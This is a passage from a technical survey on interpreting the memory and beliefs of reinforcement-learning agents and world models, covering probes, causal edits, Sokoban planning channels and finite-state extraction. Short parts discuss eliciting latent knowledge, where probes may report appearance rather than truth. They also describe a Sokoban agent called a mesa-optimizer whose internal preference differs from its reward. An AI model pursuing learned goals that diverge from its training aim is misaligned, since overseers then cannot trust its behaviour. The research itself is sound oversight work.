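A high nonlinear score shows that the information is present, but the probe may have done much of the computation. If a latent state listed every sound heard in the tiger problem, a nonlinear probe could learn to count the sounds and compute the belief, even though the agent had only stored them. A low nonlinear score is better evidence that the information is absent than a low linear score, but it applies only to that probe, with that amount of data, on the histories the auditor collected.

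### Beliefs in agents trained on reward

Lambrechts and colleagues looked for beliefs in recurrent Q-networks without choosing a form for the probe. They estimated the mutual information between the hidden state h and the belief b, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If h settles which of two equally likely beliefs is correct, the mutual information is one bit. To estimate it, they trained a network T to give high scores to pairs of h and b from the same history and low scores to mismatched pairs. The mutual information is at least

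𝔼[T(h, b)] over true pairs − log 𝔼[exp T(h, b)] over mismatched pairs

and training makes this lower bound as large as possible.

In their T-Maze, a sign at the start shows whether a treasure lies up or down at the far end of a corridor, and the agent must remember the sign until it reaches the crossroads. A corridor of length 50 gives 102 states in which the game is still going on. The belief can therefore carry at most log₂ 102 ≈ 6.67 bits, and the best networks reached about 6.5 bits of mutual information. Mutual information and return both rose during training, with a correlation of 0.82, and no network with less than 5 bits achieved the maximum return.

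An agent that could recognise the crossroads would need to remember only one bit to turn the right way. To predict value, a Q-network also has to represent how far along the corridor the agent is, because with γ = 0.98 the treasure's reward of 4 is worth 1.46 after 50 steps of discounting and 3.27 after 10.

The pattern was similar in Mountain Hike, where the agent crosses a mountainous map and observes only a noisy measure of its altitude. The correlation with return was 0.59, and it was 0.60 in a harder version that also hides the direction the agent faces. These correlations don't establish that a better record of the belief caused the higher return, since a network that trains well for any reason might improve both.

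Lambrechts and colleagues then added variables that wander at random and have no effect on reward, and gave the agent noisy observations of them. In both environments, the hidden state's mutual information with the relevant part of the belief rose during training, while its mutual information with the irrelevant part fell. Both trends continued long after the agent had found the best policy. Q-learning's loss allows an encoder to drop irrelevant detail but doesn't require it to, so these results are useful evidence of what training does in practice. With four irrelevant variables in the T-Maze, however, the hidden state still held more bits about them than about the maze, because there was more to know about them.

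The networks also carried information about the belief when the researchers replaced some or all of the agent's actions with random ones, but they carried less as the proportion of random actions rose. An auditor who probes only histories produced by the trained policy could therefore overestimate how much information the networks carry on other histories.

### When beliefs become readable

A high mutual information score doesn't show that a hidden state has compressed the history, because a state that recorded the entire history would get the highest possible score. The score also stays the same under any invertible change of code. Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) used a stricter test in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, mapping latent states to beliefs and beliefs back to latent states.

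The tiger problem shows why the second direction matters. Suppose an agent stores the number of left sounds and the number of right sounds separately. The two counts determine the belief, so the first mapping works perfectly. But the belief depends only on the difference between the counts, so the second mapping can't recover them, which shows that the agent has stored more than it needs. For each direction, Kuo and colleagues measured the error of the mapped states and how much return changed when the agent acted on those states.

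One study compared two agents that learned over families of related tasks. Each had a recurrent layer followed by a narrow layer, the bottleneck. In the first agent, every part of the network learned from reward. In the second, the encoder learned to predict the next observation and reward, and only the policy on top of the bottleneck learned from task reward.

Decoding correct beliefs from an agent's recurrent layer doesn't show that the agent has learned to infer anything, because an untrained network can pass the same test. In a game with two slot machines of unknown odds, the researchers could map an untrained network's recurrent layer to the correct belief with a small error. A random network can map different histories to different vectors, and a flexible enough probe can learn which belief goes with each vector.

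After training, both agents earned close to the best possible return in this game, but their bottlenecks differed. The error of mapping latent states to beliefs was 0.054 for the agent trained on reward and 0.018 for the one trained on prediction. The errors of mapping beliefs to latent states were 0.054 and 0.008. This second kind of error was much larger for both agents' recurrent layers, so those layers still held a lot of detail that the beliefs don't contain.

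However, in a version of the game where the odds change over time and differ between machines, beliefs were easier to decode from the bottleneck of the agent trained on reward. The error in predicting latent vectors from beliefs also depends on how large those vectors are, so comparing two networks by this error is less certain than comparing them by how well beliefs can be decoded.

The two agents differed most clearly in a game with eleven machines. One of the first ten pays 5 and the others pay 1. The eleventh pays less than most of them, but the amount indicates which machine pays 5. The agent trained on reward learned to try the eleventh machine first but did not consistently use that information. The agent trained on prediction learned the best policy, and its bottleneck matched the belief closely in both directions. It also did better when the task changed. After training on a tiger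 problem with a moving tiger and 70% reliable sounds, it scored −15.9 when the sounds became 80% reliable, compared with −25.6 for the reward-trained agent.

### Hidden physics in PokeWorld

Kuo and colleagues chose tasks small enough for an exact belief. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, used a richer environment and asked which physical quantities a latent world model retains. In their simulator, PokeWorld, a robot finger pushes an object around a flat arena. The object's mass m, drag γ and contact stiffness k change from episode to episode, but the object always looks the same. (In this environment γ stands for drag and not for the discount factor.) Its velocity v obeys

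m · dv/dt = contact force − γmv + wall force

and the size of the contact force is k times the overlap between finger and object to the power 3/2.

Each hidden quantity has a different observable effect. Mass determines how much a push changes the object's velocity. Stiffness determines the height and duration of the peak in force on the finger, but barely affects the object's path. Drag determines how quickly the object slows when it glides freely, with its speed falling as e^(−γt). An object that starts at speed 1 glides 0.66 units in 0.8 seconds (16 steps) at the simulator's lowest drag, and 0.24 units at its highest.

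The world models resembled LeWorldModel, with a transformer that summarised the sequence so far. Tan and colleagues gave some models only images, and gave others the finger's position, velocity and sense of touch as well. They trained some to predict only embeddings, and others to also predict the finger's motion, touch, or both. They then froze each model and fitted linear probes to the transformer's output after 16 steps that included contact.

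| Inputs | Targets | Mass R² | Drag R² | Stiffness R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Embeddings | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Images, finger motion, touch | Embeddings | 0.21 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Images | Embeddings, finger motion | 0.17 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| Images | Embeddings, touch | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Images | Embeddings, finger motion, touch | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Images, finger motion, touch | Embeddings, finger motion, touch | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
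| Separate network trained on all the raw inputs | The hidden quantity itself | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.78 |

A model that received touch but did not have to predict it had a stiffness score of about zero. A model that predicted touch without ever receiving it scored 0.43. When the researchers removed the moments of contact from the touch loss, the score of the model with all inputs and targets fell from 0.49 to 0.00 in a single training run.

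The squared-error loss explains this, because storing a quantity lowers the loss only if that quantity changes the average outcome. Stiffness barely affects where the object moves next, so it barely affects the next images, but it strongly affects the peak of the touch signal.

Nonlinear probes found no more than linear ones on the same data. The network's design was not the limit either. When Tan and colleagues trained the full model to output the hidden quantities directly, the stiffness score rose to 0.92 and the drag score to 0.46. This drag score is higher than the separate network's 0.41 in the last row of the table, so the separate network gives a reference value, not an upper limit.

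Predicting further ahead also raised the scores. Models that received only images and predicted only the next embedding scored 0.30 for the object's velocity, while models that also predicted 4 and 16 steps ahead scored 0.64. An object that moves 0.2 units per second faster than another is only 0.01 units further along after one step, but without drag it is 0.16 units further along after sixteen. Giving the one-step prediction three separate outputs, with the same total weight in the loss, raised the velocity score only to 0.39, so the gain came mostly from the longer horizon. With a stronger SIGReg penalty, predicting further ahead raised the position score from 0.05 to 0.90.

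### Readable and used are different properties

A probe tests whether a person can read a quantity, which leaves open whether the model's own forecasts depend on it. Tan and colleagues tested the second property with a ratio of slopes. They fitted one line for how the forecast changes with the hidden quantity and another for how the true outcome changes with it, holding the other conditions fixed:

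S = slope of the forecast / slope of the true outcome

Between the two extremes of drag above, the glide shortens by about 0.12 units for each unit of drag. If a model's predicted glide shortened by 0.06 units per unit of drag, S would be 0.5. S would be 0 if the predicted glide did not change with drag, and negative if it lengthened as drag increased.

Drag was hard to read from the full model's latent state. The probe did better on free glides than during contact, but still scored well below the 0.99 that a separate network achieved from the raw inputs. Yet the model's forecasts of glide distance had almost exactly the right dependence on drag (S = 1.04), although they were too short overall. The latent state may store the remaining glide distance. An object at speed 1 with the highest drag and an object at speed 0.36 with the lowest drag both glide about 0.24 units, so recovering the drag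 would mean dividing distance by speed, which a linear probe can't do.

The opposite also happened when Tan and colleagues trained another model with extra targets chosen to make the hidden quantities easy to read. For drag, the target was the change in the logarithm of speed over four steps, which equals −0.2γ. This model also received the object's position and velocity. A linear probe on its latent state then recovered drag almost perfectly on free glides, but the model forecast longer glides at higher drag, when higher drag shortens them. The training loss allows this because one output can depend on drag correctly while another, trained on a different target, does not.

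The result for mass was similar but less extreme. The extra targets raised the mass score at the start of a test push from 0.10 to 0.48, but the slope ratio for the predicted effect of the push rose only from 0.05 to 0.23, and the prediction error did not fall. For stiffness, readability and use rose together, probably because the model was forecasting peak force in that test, which it had trained on directly.

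To find out why mass had so little effect, Tan and colleagues froze the model and trained new prediction layers on simulated pushes. The relative error in the effect of a push was 0.34 when the new layers were trained to predict future embeddings and 0.19 when they were trained to predict the effect directly. The second figure is close to the 0.15 of a network given the true mass. They conclude that the training target of the prediction layers limits accuracy more than the content of the latent state does.

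The error fell just as far, from 0.33 to 0.19, in a control model where mass was barely readable, so the lower error doesn't require mass to be readable. The slope ratio separates the two models better. Training on the effect raised it from 0.18 to 0.60 in the model where mass was readable, but only from 0.01 to 0.06 in the control. Forecasts seem to depend on mass only if the latent state contains it and the prediction layers are trained on a target that depends on it.

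PokeWorld has only two dimensions and three hidden quantities, and the models have only about five million parameters. Larger models might retain more without special targets.

### The memories of physical robots

OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) was an early attempt to read a robot controller's memory. The policy used an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries two vectors from step to step, a cell state and a hidden state. The simulator varied quantities such as the size of the cube and the strength of gravity without telling the policy their values. The researchers added the two vectors together and trained a network with one hidden layer of 64 units to predict from the sum whether a quantity was above or below its average. They regarded success as strong evidence that the policy had learned to infer and store properties of its surroundings.

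The later result on untrained networks weakens that argument, since a random recurrent layer can also carry such information. To attribute the information to training, one would need to run the same probe on an LSTM with random weights. If the probe had failed, the result would also have been ambiguous, because adding the hidden and cell vectors can erase information. For example, a hidden value of 0.3 and a cell value of 0.5 give the same sum as a hidden value of 0.5 and a cell value of 0.3.

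Tan and colleagues repeated their comparison on recordings of real robots, though they probed world models trained on those recordings rather than the memory of a working controller. They tested whether the models kept track of the force at the robot's wrist in tasks that were absent from training. An untrained encoder that received force as an input scored 0.91, because a random network passes much of its input along. Training the same design on visual targets alone removed the force information, and the score fell to −0.16. When the model also had to predict the robot's pose and the force, it kept that information and scored 0.88.

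The model that predicted force also did so early enough to be useful. It scored 0.47 at predicting the force 0.4 seconds ahead, about the same as a network trained on the raw sensor history. The untrained model scored 0.38, and predicting no change in force scored 0.31. Hidden quantities such as mass aren't labelled in the recordings, so there is no way to test on them whether a model had inferred these quantities.

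### Agents that act against their probed beliefs

An agent can act without using information that its latent state contains, just as a model can make forecasts without using it. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this in gpt-oss-20b, a language model that writes out its reasoning before it acts. The model had to fetch a key, pass through a door and reach a goal on a grid described in text. The text showed the whole grid at every step, so the task tested the model's use of information rather than its memory.

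The belief-action gap is the difference in expected value between the best action under the agent's belief and the action it took. In the tiger problem, if the agent believes with probability 0.85 that the tiger is behind the left door, opening the right-hand door has an expected immediate reward of −6.5, and listening has a reward of −1. If we count only these rewards, an agent that opens the door has a gap of 5.5. Knowing where the tiger is would add another 11, since the agent could then always collect the 10. The total, 16.5, is the expected loss compared with an agent that knows where the tiger is. The 5.5 measures poor use of the belief, and the 11 measures the loss from uncertainty.

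Okcu and colleagues decoded the model's belief with probes, which they tested on grid states not used to fit them. Before the model reasoned, the probes correctly identified in every held-out case whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They found the exact location only 34.8% of the time, but came within one cell 95.5% of the time. After the reasoning, all of these scores were lower, and only 60.8% of the location estimates came within one cell. Even so, the model's actions fitted the decoded belief better, with the belief-action gap on held-out states falling from 0.316 to 0.199.

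These numbers depend on both the probes and an estimate of how much the model valued each state, which the researchers inferred from its choices. The resulting value model correctly predicted 29.2% of held-out actions before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for random guessing among four actions. Part of the measured gap may therefore come from a poor estimate of the model's values. Three individual failures are easier to interpret. In each, the model chose to walk into a wall, yet when the researchers asked, it correctly answered that the wall blocked that direction.

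A more direct test of whether an agent uses information in its latent state is to change the state and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. Okcu and colleagues found a place in the network from which a nonlinear probe could predict how settled the model was on an action. Pushing the activations there in a direction associated with a different action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a push in a random direction. Replacing all the activations over the last 12 tokens of the reasoning worked in 20.8% of cases at best. Adding one sentence in favour of the model's second choice usually changed its action, even when the model was at least 95% settled on another one. The failed edits don't prove that the model ignores the information, because a different edit might have worked.

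Balcells and colleagues had more success with such edits. When they swapped the part of the activations associated with one belief for the part associated with another, the language model's predictions moved toward those of the new belief. Inserting a random belief had no such effect. But the belief includes the next-letter probabilities, and changing those alone might be enough to shift the predictions. Neither kind of edit shows the steps a network takes to turn its state into an action, which is a question for circuit analysis.

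### Cases that nobody can check

All these methods need the true value of the quantity for at least some histories. A simulator can supply it, but outside a simulator, people often provide the labels, and they may be wrong in the cases that matter most. AI safety researchers call the resulting problem "eliciting latent knowledge".

Suppose people watch a robot's camera images and label whether a ball is inside a box. An auditor uses the labels to fit a probe to the robot's latent state. That state might contain both whether the ball is in the box and whether it looks that way on camera. If the two agree in every labelled case, a probe that reads either one will get a perfect score, including on held-out episodes. If the ball then rolls behind the box and looks on camera as if it is inside, a probe for the ball's actual location and a probe for its appearance will disagree. The auditor can't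 tell from the labels which of these probes they have. More labels of the same kind won't help, because people would mislabel this case too.

A linear probe is not guaranteed to find the truth before the appearance, because the truth may not be simpler to read from the latent state. Training an encoder to predict camera images directly encourages it to represent how things look.

Probes can lose accuracy even on new cases that people can check. On the second of the two robots that Tan and colleagues studied, the probe for force scored 0.87 on new episodes of familiar tasks and 0.56 on new tasks, in a single training run. The force sensor made it possible to detect this drop. In the ball example, a second camera behind the box could provide the same check, if the auditor keeps its images from both the robot and the people who label the data. If no sensor or simulator can supply the true value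 in some cases, a probe's score on checkable cases can't establish that it reports the true value in the uncheckable ones.

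## Recovering the algorithm a recurrent agent runs

Okcu et al. and Balcells et al. edited the activations of language models to test whether the models used the information that probes had found. Researchers can run the same test on a recurrent agent's latent state. If the edits reliably change the agent's behaviour as predicted, the next step is to work out how the network computes the edited quantity and turns it into an action.

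### Editing the latent state

Suppose an agent in the tiger problem seems to store the number of left sounds minus the number of right sounds, and opens a door when one side leads by two. After one sound from the left, the count is 1 and the agent listens. If the agent acts on the count, changing it to 2 should make the agent open the right-hand door. Changing it to −1 should make no immediate difference, but one more sound from the right should then make the agent open the left-hand door. The second prediction is more demanding because it tests how the agent updates the count as well as how it acts on it. The researcher should write down both predictions before making the edits.

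Most networks spread a quantity over several coordinates. One encoder in the earlier cart example stored x + v and x − v, so a cart at 2 metres moving at 1 metre per second had the latent state (3, 1). To raise the encoded velocity to 3 metres per second without changing the position, a researcher has to set the latent state to (5, −1). Changing only the first coordinate to 5 would encode a cart at 3 metres moving at 2 metres per second.

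The general method converts the latent state h to coordinates Wh that separate the quantities, replaces some of them, and converts back:

ĥ = W⁻¹[ (I − D)Wh + DWh′ ]

Here I is the identity matrix, and h′ is a latent state from another episode, which supplies the new values. D is a diagonal matrix with ones for the coordinates to copy and zeros for the rest. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes how distributed alignment search learns W. The method freezes the network and trains W until the edits produce the behaviour the hypothesis predicts, then tests W on new edits.

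This search can succeed too easily if the conversion is nonlinear. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a flexible enough conversion can match any network to any algorithm.

Edits also need controls. Writing the old value back should change nothing, and an edit of the same size in a random direction shows how often disturbance alone produces the predicted behaviour. Unrelated behaviour should also stay the same.

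In a recurrent network, an edit to the hidden state may fade before it affects an action. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that attempted the same maze or game level repeatedly without clearing their memory. Once the agents had adapted, their hidden states followed a repeating loop and returned to it after a small disturbance. A single edit could therefore leave the agent's actions unchanged even if the agent uses the edited quantity, so researchers may have to repeat the edit at every step.

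### States that never occur in normal operation

An edit can produce a latent state that the network would never reach by itself. Suppose all natural states lie within a circle of radius 1. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle at 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that exchanging coordinates must eventually produce a state outside the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the coordinates. They also measured three common editing methods, and all three produced states outside the natural distribution.

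Such a state can make a false hypothesis look true. For example, a tiger agent might store its count twice, as n and m, and open doors according to m alone. It might also have a unit that computes n − m and feeds the "open right" output. In normal play n and m are always equal, so this unit stays at zero. If a researcher changes n from 0 to 2 and leaves m alone, the unit switches on and the agent opens the right-hand door. The researcher would conclude that the agent acts on n, although n has no influence in normal play.

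Leaving the natural region can also be harmless, for example if the later layers ignore the direction of the change. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting reward models, has a check that tries to separate the two cases. It fits a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ to natural activations and computes the distance of an edited activation a from them:

D = √( (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ) )

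By default, the library flags edits with D above 2. It classes a flagged edit as potentially misleading if its effect is at least a tenth of the original output difference the researcher is trying to explain. But D grows with the number of coordinates. For a Gaussian with 32 coordinates, the average of D² is 32, so even a typical natural state has a D of about 5.7. It would be safer to set the threshold from natural states not used in the fit.

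Another approach is to train the conversion W to keep edited states close to natural ones. Grant and colleagues did this without reducing the accuracy of the edits. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* objects that their method reduces the overall distance but does not target the misleading part.

### Plans in a Sokoban agent

The most detailed work of this kind concerns Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent sees the whole board, so it does not need memory to know where things are, but it can use its latent state to keep working on a plan from one step to the next.

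In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent trained from reward without a separate world model. Its network has three recurrent layers and runs all of them three times before each move. Each layer's memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers for every square.

They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer to either. A probe given only the 32 numbers for that square did much better than one given the same square of the visible board. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the decoded plans became more accurate, as one would expect if the network was using the time to improve them.

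To test whether the agent followed these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. At every step, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the agent's memory at positions along the short route. They also added the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route, until the agent had made that move. They counted the edits as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

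| Layer edited | Agent's own route, probe vectors | Agent's own route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors of similar length worked surprisingly often for the agent's own route, though some worked much more often than others. Perhaps many large disturbances on the short route are enough to make the agent avoid it. Edits to the box's route in the third layer give clearer evidence, because random vectors almost never worked there. Each column covers 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting only 25 designs.

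### Reading the plan from single channels

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler description of the plans in another network of the same design. A channel is one of the 32 numbers that a layer stores for every square, so the three layers have 96 channels. In a channel for "box moves right", a high value on a square means that if a box is there, the agent will push it right. Anyone who knows what each channel represents can read the plan from the hidden state without a probe, after correcting for some channels being shifted a square or two relative to the board.

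The researchers labelled the channels by inspecting each one. They found 20 for box movements, 10 for the agent's movements and 29 that combine several directions. They call these 59 the path channels. Another 8 channels represent the next action, 8 mainly mark targets, and 21 have no clear meaning.

To test the labels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what some channels had stored from the previous step and let the network recompute those channels from the current observation. This removes the channels' memory but keeps their values closer to normal than setting them to zero throughout would. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels does not fully explain the difference.

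They also edited channels to change the agent's action, using 10,000 moves from ordinary play.

| What the researchers edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels that cover the whole board | 99.7% |
| Next-action channels at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Directions from a box-movement probe | 82.5% |
| Directions from an agent-movement probe | 20.7% |

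The near-perfect scores at the top are the least informative about planning, because the output layer reads the action from those channels. For box movements, the channel and probe scores have overlapping margins of error. The channels' advantage over probes is clear only for the agent's own movements. Both scores are low there, partly because these channels don't matter while the agent is pushing a box. These percentages can't be compared with those of Bush and colleagues, who required the agent to follow a new route through a whole level.

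### From stored plans to an algorithm

Since the channels have known meanings, the weights between them can be read as rules. The network uses convolutions, which apply the same small grid of weights, called a kernel, at every square. Taufeeque and colleagues describe an algorithm with four parts:

1. Kernels that detect boxes, targets and the agent start short pieces of path next to them.
2. Other kernels extend each piece by one square at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets. Straight extensions have larger weights than turns.
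3. Walls produce negative values. The same kernels carry these back along the path and erase it, so another route can take over.
4. Where two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

To test the third part, the researchers looked for moments when part of a plan was fading next to a negative value, and made that value positive. This stopped the fading 85.1% of the time in channels for moves more than about ten steps away, but only 48.9% of the time in channels for nearer moves. They suggest that negative values in the channels for nearer moves also have other functions.

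If the agent runs this algorithm, it should prefer short routes only because they usually connect first, since the algorithm doesn't measure path length. The researchers gave the network a starting hidden state that contained two unfinished routes to a target, one 13 squares long and the other 7, with two squares missing from each. The network chose the longer route, but when they removed a third square from that route, it chose the shorter one.

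The training reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, so the network's internal preference differs from it, although the two usually agree in ordinary play. Taufeeque and colleagues consider the agent a mesa-optimizer, an AI safety term for a learned system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning.

The algorithm also explains why the agent fails on large boards. Paths weaken as they get longer, and the agent had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. It could not solve zigzag levels larger than 15 × 15. Multiplying the weights that update the hidden state by 1.2 let it solve zigzag levels up to 25 × 25, but a larger factor could make the plans unstable.

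The explanation is still partial. The researchers used a linear formula to predict each channel's activity from the contents of the board and the agent's future moves. The correlation between predicted and real activity was 0.66 for box-movement channels (about 44% of the variance) and 0.51 for agent-movement channels. These are lower bounds, since the true relationship may not be linear. The algorithm also doesn't explain when the agent switches from one box to another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes its plan. However, an automatic version of the labelling found similar channels and extension kernels in four more networks trained from different random starting points.

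### Memory circuits in DreamerV3

Inspecting channels by hand becomes impractical in larger agents. *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3* (Sobotka, 2025) used gradient descent to search for circuits, small parts of the network that are sufficient for a behaviour. Such methods typically give each parameter a multiplier between 0 and 1, then train the multipliers to switch off as many parameters as possible without reducing performance. Sobotka's smallest circuits kept full task performance with 0.16% of the original parameters.

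This shows that a small circuit is enough for the task, but the full network may not rely on it. Sobotka also found that applying the circuits to undertrained models, by switching off all other parameters, improved those models. Choosing which parameters to keep can therefore add skill that the full network did not have. A stronger test would be to remove the circuit from the full network and check whether the agent's memory fails.

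Sobotka then used the circuits to choose which of the model's parameters to edit to change the agent's behaviour. These edits succeeded 90% of the time on average. Unlike edits to the latent state, they persist in later episodes.

### Turning a recurrent policy into a finite-state machine

For some agents, a table can replace the entire memory. The table describes a finite-state machine, which has a fixed list of states and a rule that gives the next state for each current state and observation. If each state also specifies an action, the machine is a policy.

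Suppose an agent in the tiger problem only recommends a door and never opens one, so the sounds continue. It recommends the right-hand door when left sounds lead by two, the left-hand door when right sounds lead by two, and waiting otherwise. Its latent state has two numbers. The first is the number of left sounds minus the number of right sounds, capped at 2 and −2. The second records the last sound as 1 for left, −1 for right and 0 at the start. Both are slightly noisy, so the state might be (1.03, −0.96).

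Extraction begins by quantising the latent state, which means replacing each vector with the nearest of a limited set of codes. Here, rounding to whole numbers turns (1.03, −0.96) into (1, −1). Running the agent for many episodes and recording every change of code then gives a list of transitions. Nine codes occur:

(2, 1), (1, 1), (1, −1), (0, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1), (−2, −1)

Finally, we merge codes that always lead to the same recommendations. We first group the codes by their current recommendation. This puts (2, 1) and (−2, −1) in groups of their own and leaves seven codes that recommend waiting. We then split any group whose members lead to different groups after the same sound. A left sound takes both codes with a count of 1 to "right-hand door", and a right sound takes both codes with a count of −1 to "left-hand door". The three codes with a count of 0 lead to neither.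 No further splits are necessary, so the nine codes become five states:

| State | After a left sound | After a right sound | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1 | −2 | Left-hand door |
| −1 | 0 | −2 | Wait |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | Wait |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | Wait |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | Right-hand door |

The second number has disappeared, which shows that the agent's record of the last sound never affects its recommendations.

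Real latent states rarely lie so close to whole numbers. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018) introduced a way to learn the codes. The method trains a small network to compress each hidden state into a few units, each limited to −1, 0 or 1, and then reconstruct it. A second network does the same for features of the observations. Inserting both networks into the original policy makes its memory discrete. Performance right after insertion was often very close to the original's, and training the new policy to imitate the original can recover some of the loss. Ten units allow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 codes, although an agent may use only a few of them.

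Merging can make a machine harder to understand. *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2020), which examined policies for seven Atari games and three control tasks, points out that merging can combine states with different meanings. In the table above, for example, the agent waits in state 0 both when it has heard nothing and when it has heard a left and a right, so the state doesn't distinguish no evidence from conflicting evidence.

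### Verifying the extracted machine

A machine with few states can be checked exhaustively. In *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020) combine an extracted machine with a finite model of the environment. They then use existing verification software to determine whether the combination meets a stated requirement, such as reaching a goal with at least a given probability.

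For the five-state machine, one requirement might be that its first recommended door hides the tiger in less than 1% of games. Let the tiger be on the left, so that each sound comes from the left with probability 0.85, and let xₙ be the probability of a wrong first recommendation from state n. Then

x₁ = 0.15x₀

x₋₁ = 0.85x₀ + 0.15

x₀ = 0.85x₁ + 0.15x₋₁

The solution is x₀ = 0.0225 / 0.745 ≈ 0.03, so the machine fails. About three quarters of the errors come from hearing two misleading sounds at the start, which has a probability of 0.0225. Waiting for a lead of three would reduce the error to about 0.5%, but the machine would need more states.

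Carr and colleagues use this kind of diagnostic information when a machine fails. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes the procedure as a cycle of training the network, extracting a machine, evaluating it and improving the policy. The cycle may never find a policy that meets the requirement, even if one exists, because the general problem is undecidable. An earlier version, presented in *Counterexample-Guided Strategy Improvement for POMDPs Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019), often came close to the best possible result but could not guarantee it. That paper left continuous states for future work.

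*Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposed two ways to extract finite-state machines that sample actions from learned probabilities. One applies Alergia, an algorithm that learns machines from recorded sequences, to the policy's observations and actions. The other trains a recurrent network with an encoding of its hidden states. Both fit the machine to the original policy's decisions on sampled episodes.

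The guarantee from verification covers the extracted machine and the model of the environment, but not the original network, which may behave differently after histories that the samples missed. A cautious designer would therefore deploy the machine rather than the network. The model also requires the probabilities T and O, which most learning agents don't have.

### Where extraction breaks down

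Extraction works well on small discrete tasks because a good policy may need only a few memory states, and recorded episodes can cover nearly all the transitions between them. It also helps if the network's hidden states return to the same places after small disturbances, as Li and colleagues observed, since rounding errors then tend to die out.

A network that keeps a count without a cap has no exact finite equivalent. If the recorded episodes never contain a lead greater than two, extraction produces the five-state machine. After four left sounds followed by two right sounds, the network's count is 2 and it selects the right-hand door. The machine's count stops at 2 after the second left sound and falls to 0 after the two right sounds, so the machine selects waiting.

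Rounding can also erase slow changes. Suppose a network measures time by adding 0.01 to a coordinate at every step, starting from 0. If the extracted machine rounds to the nearest 0.1 after each step, the coordinate returns to 0 every time, so the machine cannot measure time. Finer rounding would fix this but increase the number of states.

The number of states also multiplies when an agent remembers several independent things. Ten yes-or-no facts require 1,024 states, and thirty require about a billion. In the Sokoban network, the 59 path channels hold 5,900 numbers on a board of 100 squares, so a finite-state machine could need an enormous number of states, one for each partial plan. The kernels give a much shorter description, because the same rule for extending a path applies at every square.

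## Testing whether the latent state moves as the environment does

We can check an extracted finite-state machine by running it and the original network on the same histories. We can compare a world model's latent dynamics with the environment in a similar way. We start the model and the environment from the same situation, apply the same actions to both, and encode the environment's final observation. If the latent dynamics are accurate, the predicted latent state should match the encoded one.

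### Two conditions and a score

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call a latent world model faithful if it has transition consistency and no two states of the environment share a latent state. The second condition rules out collapse. An agent can act optimally without meeting it, since an information state may drop details that don't affect reward. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider include it because they want a model that can serve any task in the same environment.

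They measure the first condition with latent rollout consistency (LRC). The procedure has five steps:

1. Run a policy in the real environment for many episodes, and record the observations and actions.
2. Encode the start of each episode.
3. Apply the latent dynamics H times with the recorded actions and no new observations, which gives the prediction ẑ.
4. Encode the real observations up to step H, which gives the target z.
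5. Compare ẑ with z across all episodes.

For each coordinate of the latent state, the comparison gives an R² score. LRC is the average of these scores, weighted by how much each coordinate varies between episodes. The formula simplifies to

LRC(H) = 1 − Σₑ ‖zₑ − ẑₑ‖² / Σₑ ‖zₑ − z̄‖²

where e runs over episodes and z̄ is the average target at step H. The scale is that of R², with 100% for perfect prediction and 0% for predicting the average every time. Dividing every latent state by 100 leaves LRC unchanged, whereas it would make an ordinary prediction loss look 10,000 times better.

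Suppose a cart rolls without friction, and its starting position and velocity are independent with variance 1. The encoder stores only position, and the latent dynamics predict that nothing changes. After 10 steps of 0.02 seconds, the position has a variance of 1 + 0.2² = 1.04 and the prediction error has a variance of 0.04, so LRC is 96%. It drops to 74% after 30 steps and 20% after 100. A high score over a short horizon may therefore mean only that little has changed yet. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider include a baseline that predicts no change, which shows how much of a score can be achieved without predicting any movement.

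### What the score can hide

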